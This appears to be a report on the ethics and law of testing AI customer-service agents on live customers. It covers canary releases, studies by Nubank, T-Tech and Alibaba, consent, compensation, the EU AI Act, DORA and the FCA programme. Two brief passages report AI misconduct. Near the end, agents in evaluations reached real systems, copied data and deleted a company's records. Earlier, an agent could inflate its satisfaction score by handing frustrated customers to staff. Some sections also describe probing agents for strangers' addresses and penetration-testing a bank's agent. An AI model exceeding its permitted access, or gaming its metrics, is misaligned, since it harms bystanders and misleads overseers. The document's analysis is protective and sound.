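A canary release gives a new version to a small share of live users first, with a way to withdraw it. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to that version, only 1% of all requests fail, compared with 20% if everyone receives it. A canary release therefore harms fewer customers, but those who receive the new version still face a 20% failure rate.

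A canary release can also be too small or too short to reveal much. Google recommends running it long enough to cover a representative mix of requests, and at busy times if problems are likely to appear under heavy load. It also recommends running the old and new versions side by side, because a holiday or a sale can distort a comparison between this week and last week. Even then, one version can affect the other. If the retailer's new agent passes more complaints to staff, customers of both versions wait longer, and the difference between the versions looks smaller than it is.

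The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. Waze is a Google Cloud customer, the estimate appears on Google Cloud's own blog, and it concerns software faults in general, not AI agents.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of the digital bank Nubank, describes canary releases of ten variants of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. The bank started each variant at 1% of traffic and used automated checks to drop the unpromising ones. Nubank has more than 100 million customers, so even 1% can be a lot of people. A live test should therefore limit the number of customers as well as the percentage.

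Customer satisfaction with Nubank's agent rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who solved their problem without a person rose by 29. But the bank measures satisfaction with the agent separately from satisfaction with its staff. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can therefore improve its score by passing frustrated customers to a person, and later variants did get better at spotting frustration. These transfers are unlikely to explain the whole gain, since more customers also managed without a person. The retailer should therefore count everyone who starts with the new version, even if a member of staff finishes the conversation.

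The bank later reduced the number of live tests by screening candidates in simulation. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tried 29 configurations of a card-management agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. They chose one, improved it and tested it on customers in about 8,400 sessions. Testing all 29 live at that scale would have taken about 240,000 sessions.

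In simulation, the chosen model failed an information-retrieval check 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model it would replace. The team reduced these failures before any customer used the new model. In the live test, the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.82 percentage points, and satisfaction didn't change significantly. The authors work for Nubank and the company that makes the simulator, so both employers benefit from a good result. The simulation used invented tool responses, so it couldn't reveal faults in the bank's own systems.

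### Catching mistakes before they reach customers

Having staff approve the agent's refunds lets the retailer find a flaw while preventing most of the harm. Suppose the agent gets 1% of refunds wrong, and staff catch 90% of those mistakes before the customer is affected. A test of 300 conversations then harms 0.3 customers on average instead of three, and staff still have a 93% chance of catching at least one mistake.

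Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* how their company, T-Tech, gradually relaxed this kind of approval. At first, employees approved every action that could affect a customer, such as sending a message. Later, a second model judged which actions were reliable enough to go ahead, but an employee still reviewed the last step of each case. The company let the system finish some cases alone only after these two stages. If performance on one type of request falls below a set limit, T-Tech turns automation off for that type and goes back to approval.

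During the approval stage, employees accepted about 87% of the system's clicks on controls but only 51% of the messages it wrote. Of all rejections, 37% came from employees' preferences or optional steps rather than errors. Approval let employees correct bad messages before customers read them. T-Tech later ran live tests with about 15,000 customers per group. Compared with a fully human service, the system reduced employees' active time per customer by 39%, with no significant difference in how correctly it resolved cases.

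Refund caps limit how much the agent can pay without approval. For example, the retailer could lower the cap from $200 to $50 during the test and send larger claims to staff. This protects the company from overpaying, but it doesn't protect a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses. To protect her, the retailer should let the agent approve small refunds by itself but have staff check every refusal and partial payment.

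The retailer should also make sure repeating an action can't cause extra harm. Gupta and colleagues note that an AI model may retry an action if it gets an unclear response. A well-designed refund tool would pay the customer only once, however many times the agent submitted the same request.

### An easy route to a person

In August 2024 Alibaba ran a live trial of a customer-service agent on Taobao, its online marketplace. Four academics and an Alibaba employee report the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise the agent for 17 days. The agent handled only standard requests, which made up less than a tenth of all chats, and each of its chats had a supervisor who could take over.

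In the group with the agent, average ratings for standard requests were 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. Those customers were not significantly more likely to come back with the same problem within a week, so the agent may have resolved their problems but left them less satisfied.

How much a person could help in a chat depended on when she took over. Wang and colleagues compared the agent's 11,069 chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. When monitoring software called in a worker because the request was too difficult for the agent, ratings were about as good as in the chats handled by people alone. When the software called in a worker only after detecting frustration, ratings were 0.928 points lower, and the customer was 6 percentage points more likely to contact Taobao again. Workers who took over on their own initiative usually did so earlier, and ratings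 in those chats were 0.524 points lower. Alibaba didn't randomly decide which chats a worker would take over, so some of these differences may reflect harder problems or angrier customers.

Ratings were also 0.858 points lower in chats that the agent finished alone. A retailer that waits for signs of frustration would therefore miss many unhappy customers. It should offer a button to reach a person from the first message and have enough staff available to answer.

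Only 17% of the chats in the study received a rating. At that rate, the retailer would need about 1,800 conversations to collect 300 ratings. It can expose fewer people by measuring something it can check in every conversation, such as whether the correct refund arrived.

Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. Managers may have followed the results as they came in. Overall ratings hadn't changed significantly, partly because workers did better on the requests they still handled themselves. But if managers had already set the release date, the trial couldn't have affected their decision, so it would have failed the necessity rule.

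### Choosing participants and asking for consent

The retailer should leave out the customers who have the most to lose. For example, it could exclude customers with large claims or unresolved complaints, and anyone who has asked for extra protection for their address. It can't identify every vulnerable customer from its records, and asking people about their health or finances would create more sensitive data to protect, so it should let anyone choose the old version without giving a reason.

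A test can't show how well the agent serves people who were excluded from it. If the retailer leaves out customers who struggle with written English, then gives them the new version after a successful test, they get a version that hasn't been tested with people like them. It is safer to pay volunteers with similar difficulties to use test accounts first. Staff can then keep approving the agent's decisions for the excluded customers after the main test ends.

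The retailer can ask customers for consent and still compare the two versions fairly. It can tell them that it is testing a new agent that may make mistakes with refunds, and ask whether they want to take part. It can then randomly give half of those who agree the new version and half the old one. If it instead compared people who agreed with people who refused, the new version might look better only because its customers were more patient. If 60% agree, the retailer must ask about 1,000 people to get 300 in each group. Strictly, the results apply only to the kind of customer who agrees.

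Telling customers about the test without giving them a choice protects them less than letting them choose. A customer who is told that the agent is new may check her refund, but she still has to accept the risk to get help.

### Repairing the harm

Some customers may lose money despite these precautions. Staff should check every conversation in the test, because a shopper who receives $140 instead of $180 may not notice or bother to complain. At five minutes each, checking 300 conversations takes 25 hours, while checking 5,000 takes more than 400. A small test therefore does less harm, and the harm is easier to repair.

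When the retailer makes up a customer's shortfall, it should tell her what went wrong and correct its records, since a wrongly refused refund could make her next claim look suspicious. If she spent an hour arguing with the agent, it could also compensate her for her time.

When staff find a flaw, they should search earlier conversations for the same mistake. If the old version also underpaid people who used gift cards, the retailer owes them money too, even though they were not in the test.

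## What do laws and professional rules require?

A retailer that tests an ordinary refund agent on its customers probably doesn't need a regulator's permission. The EU's detailed rules for live tests apply to AI systems in sensitive areas and to security tests of large financial firms. In the UK, the financial regulator works with firms that volunteer to test AI on real customers. Most other tests come only under general law, such as data-protection and consumer law, which applies even when the harm happens in a test.

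### Real-world tests under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a system's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this, in a passage reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The aim must be to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the Act, the retailer can therefore run its agent on invented orders in a copy of the shop without asking for permission.

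Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act set the conditions for real-world tests of high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows their current wording. The Act classifies systems as high-risk largely by their use. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024) gives biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and employment as examples. The Act's list also includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

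An agent that only deals with parcels and refunds isn't on the list. The Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, whether or not the agent is being tested. If the retailer used an agent to interview job applicants, as Andon Labs does in San Francisco, or to decide which shoppers could buy on credit, testing it on people in the EU would probably come under Article 60.

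If the retailer wants to test an agent that shortlists applicants for warehouse jobs, it must first send the national market surveillance authority a plan describing the test's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the test counts as approved, except in countries whose law doesn't allow approval by silence. A test could therefore go ahead without any official having read the plan. The retailer must also register the test in an EU database.

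The test may last only as long as its objectives require, up to six months. The retailer can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority in advance and explains why. Article 60 doesn't cap the number of people in the test. At 50,000 conversations a month, a six-month test could involve 300,000 conversations, although the authority could object to a plan on that scale.

Before taking part, each applicant must freely give informed consent. Under Article 61, the retailer must explain the test's purpose, any inconvenience, how long she will take part and how she can ask the retailer to reverse or disregard the agent's decision. She can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason and without suffering for it, and can ask the retailer to delete her data permanently. But an applicant who needs the job may doubt that refusing is safe. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement,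 when asking would make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the people in it, and the data must be deleted afterwards.

Qualified people with the authority to intervene must oversee the test, and the retailer must be able to reverse and disregard the agent's decisions. Staff can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist if the job is still open, but they can't undo an email sent to the wrong person. It is unclear whether sending an email counts as a decision under Article 60.

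The retailer must report serious incidents to the authority. It must also limit the harm immediately, suspend the test until it can, or end the test. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A $40 underpayment wouldn't qualify, but a leaked address might, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The retailer is also liable under ordinary liability law for any damage the test causes.

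Article 60 is stricter about consent than many companies are, but it doesn't contain the necessity rule, so the retailer doesn't have to consider whether recruited people or a simulation could answer the question instead. It can choose a live test for convenience, as long as the test lasts no longer than its objectives require. Some of this may change, because the European Commission still has to specify what a testing plan must contain. Any ethical review that other laws require still applies.

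Article 60 is also of little use to outside auditors. It lets a system's provider run a test, alone or with companies that will use the system. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and releases it or puts it into service under its own name. A university researcher can't apply to test somebody else's recruitment agent. And because Article 60 covers only the period before release, it may not apply to a new version of an agent already in use.

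### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of formal amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 60 previously covered only the Act's list of sensitive uses. The amendments extended it to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. They didn't change the rules on consent, time limits or reversing decisions.

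A new Article 60a lets EU countries allow real-world tests of AI in a second group of products, which includes machinery and aircraft. A country that does so must require an agreed testing plan and most of the protections in Article 60. It doesn't have to require that the system's decisions be reversible, presumably because a machine's movement can't be undone. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions.

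Companies can also test in an AI regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme run by a public authority. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gives each country until 2 August 2027 to have one running. The plan for a sandbox project must include the plan for any real-world test within it.

The same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems in use before those dates will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. In late 2026, a company could therefore release its recruitment agent to every applicant without meeting the high-risk duties. To run a real-world test on 300 applicants first, it would need a plan, an authority's approval and each applicant's consent. This gives the company a reason to skip the test, although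 employment and data-protection law would apply either way. The delay also casts some doubt on Article 60, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

### Security tests that must use live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers. The legal definition describes a controlled test of a firm's critical live production systems (Springlex, 2025).

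The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the technical standards, which apply to the most important banks, to payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and to large insurers, stock exchanges and similar institutions. The authority can exempt a firm if a test isn't justified. According to the standards, testing live systems could crash them or cause a firm to lose, alter or disclose data. Ordinary penetration tests often examine one system in isolation, so they don't show how a firm's people, processes and technology would together withstand an attack.

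A retailer doesn't have to run these tests, but a bank might. If the bank's customer-service agent can move money, testers could attack it as part of a critical function. They would look for a way past the bank's defences, and might not learn whether the agent gives honest customers the right answers.

A small control team inside the firm manages the test, under a lead who is responsible for it day to day. The staff who defend the firm's systems don't know about the test, because they would be more alert if they did. The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, takes part in every phase and reviews the decisions that most affect safety. This is much closer supervision than Article 60 provides.

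Before the test, the control team must assess the risks, including harm to third parties and the possibility that the firm won't fully restore its systems. Throughout the test, the team must review the potential effects on the financial sector. Testers may not deliberately interrupt critical functions or add systems to the scope without authorisation. The firm must normally choose outside testers with at least five references and insurance against negligence and misconduct. Afterwards, the testers delete any passwords they obtained and remove the software they installed.

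If testers get stuck, the standards also let the control team, with the authority's agreement, give them information or access so that they can move on to the next stage. This help is known as a leg-up. Evaluators of AI agents could do the same, so that an agent stuck on a nearly impossible task has another way forward.

Testers must use kill switches, tied to the scope and dates of the test, to limit how far the testing can spread. If the firm's staff detect the attack and start responding as if it were real, the control team contains the response where necessary. The attack phase should last at least 12 weeks, so the control team needs to be available for months.

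Nobody asks the bank's customers for consent. Only the control team, the firm's management, the testers, the researchers who supply information about likely attackers, and the authority may know about the test. As in tests for housing discrimination, warning people could spoil the result. But unlike an estate agent under investigation, a bank customer faces risk from a test that doesn't examine her conduct.

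### The FCA's AI Live Testing

AI Live Testing, a programme run by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is closer to a test of a customer-service agent. Firms try out AI systems in live markets, with real customers, while the FCA and Advai, a company that evaluates AI, advise them. The programme is voluntary and firms compete for places, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service* (2025). The retailer couldn't join with its refund agent, because the programme is for AI that matters to financial services.

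The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires a firm to already have a working system, have identified its risks and have done some testing before deployment. Firms at an earlier stage can apply to a separate programme that supplies synthetic data. This partly implements the idea of replacing live users where possible, but the terms don't require a firm to show that only a live test can answer its question.

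Participation has three phases. First, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system does and how it could harm customers or markets. They then examine the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring plans. Finally, the firm runs the system with customers, monitors it for the agreed risks and evaluates the results with the FCA.

The terms require an approach to dealing with potential harm, but leave the details to each case. They set no common rule on consent, the number of customers or compensation. The FCA can give a firm individual guidance and waive or modify some of its rules. It can also end a firm's participation at any time, but this wouldn't necessarily take the system away from customers. To do that, the FCA might have to use its separate powers over the firms it authorises.

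The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) chose eight more for the second, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include support for investors, explanations of credit scores and agents that make payments. A payment agent could cost a customer much more than a late parcel would, so it would be useful to know how the firms limited that risk.

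The FCA expects to publish an evaluation of the programme in the first quarter of 2027, later than its original target of towards the end of 2026. Until then, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the programme protects customers better than a firm's own checks. Favourable results might not apply to less prepared or less willing firms, because the FCA selected firms that were well prepared and willing to work with it. The terms state that the programme doesn't cover AI auditing or certification, so a firm can't present its participation as an official finding that its agent is safe.

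### Researchers who test without an invitation

Many companies publish a vulnerability-disclosure policy that sets out how outside researchers may look for security flaws. Companies typically ask researchers to use their own accounts, stop if they come across other people's data, and avoid disrupting the service. In return, the company usually promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow the terms in good faith.

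These terms suit some tests of the retailer's agent. Two volunteers who ask the agent for each other's addresses would be using their own accounts. Sending 500 invented complaints would probably break the rule against disruption. But many policies cover only security flaws, so a researcher testing whether the agent treats speakers of some dialects worse than others may not have permission. The duty to stop is also harder to follow with an automated auditor, which could collect hundreds of addresses before a person looked at the first. A researcher using one needs software that ends the test when it detects a name or address she didn't invent.

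Brundage and colleagues recommend that policymakers and AI developers create targeted safe harbours, which would protect good-faith safety researchers and auditors from legal consequences if they followed established best practices. The safe harbours should also avoid a liability gap, in which nobody is legally responsible for the harm. A company can give up its own right to sue a researcher, but it can't give up the rights of a customer whose address the researcher obtained. If a law protected researchers from every claim, the customer would have to bear the loss.

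A researcher who tests an agent without permission may break computer-misuse law. In the UK, it is a crime to access a computer's data knowing that the access is unauthorised, and US law punishes intentional access without authorisation. A researcher who asks a public agent about her own order is using it as intended, but she takes a much greater legal risk if she gets it to open a stranger's order.

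Data-protection law applies to researchers as well as companies. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who collects customers' names and addresses for an audit needs a legal basis. The AI Act leaves these rules in place. A retailer that leaks personal data during a test must normally notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the affected customers is high, the retailer must usually tell them too. Customers can claim compensation for damage caused by a violation of the GDPR.

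Professional rules for auditors mostly concern independence rather than harm to customers. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe codes that require auditors to be free of compromising interests, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, that requires certification bodies to be impartial. UK guidance from 2026 recommends that people outside the project team test public-sector AI, but doesn't specify how independent they must be. Such rules make an audit's findings more credible, but an impartial auditor can still harm customers, for example by emailing the wrong person. The mystery-shopping guidelines from the Market Research Society and ESOMAR are more relevant to customer service because they also protect the business being tested.

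### How the rules compare

| | AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Threat-led tests under DORA | FCA AI Live Testing | Typical disclosure terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who follows them? | Providers of high-risk systems | Large financial firms and their testers | Firms that volunteer and win a place | Researchers who rely on a company's permission |
| Do they cover the retailer's refund agent? | No | No | No | Only if the retailer's policy includes it |
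| Must a live test be necessary? | Only its length | The authority can exempt firms where a test isn't justified | Some earlier testing is compulsory | Usually no explicit rule |
| Do customers consent? | Yes, with an exception for law enforcement | No, because the test is secret | No common rule | Researchers avoid the question by using their own accounts |
| What limits the test? | Six months, with one extension, and reversible decisions | An agreed scope and no deliberate disruption | Safeguards agreed case by case | No disruption |
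| What stops it? | A serious incident, if the provider can't limit the harm immediately | Kill switches tied to scope and dates | The FCA can end a firm's participation | Finding other people's data |
| What happens after harm? | Reporting of serious incidents, and liability under general law | Restoration of systems, with insurance for outside testers | An approach agreed for each case | General law |

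The AI Act has the strongest rules on consent, and the security tests have the closest supervision. None of the four requires a company to show that a less harmful method couldn't answer its question well enough, so a retailer that follows the necessity rule holds itself to a stricter standard than any of them imposes.

### What general law leaves to bystanders

A live user usually has some relationship with the company. If the retailer's agent wrongly refuses a refund during a test, the shopper is still entitled to her money and knows whom to ask for it, but a bystander may not know that a test took place.

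Even Article 60 gives bystanders little protection. The Act defines the subject of a real-world test as a person who participates in it, so the rules on consent and withdrawal don't cover a stranger who receives a misdirected email. She could use the liability rule, which covers any damage the test causes, but that rule relies on existing liability law. If the email only wasted her time, she probably has no claim worth pursuing.

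The Act's definition of real-world testing is also weak because it excludes tests in simulated environments. These incidents happened because Irregular and Anthropic wrongly thought that their evaluations were simulated. A company in the EU that made the same mistake would have no reason to seek approval under Article 60, and it is doubtful that the article would apply even after an agent reached a real website.

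Criminal law isn't much help either, because computer-misuse offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended. Testers who believed their target was invented may not have committed one. People whose data an agent copied may have rights under the GDPR, if it applies. A company whose records an agent deleted would first have to discover the break-in and find out who was responsible, and none of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents raised the alarm. The company might then have to prove that the testers were negligent, using evidence that the testers hold.

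The retailer can close part of this gap through its contracts. It can require outside testers to have insurance against negligence, as the EU's financial rules do, and to tell bystanders promptly about any harm. It can also promise to compensate bystanders without making them prove anyone was at fault.
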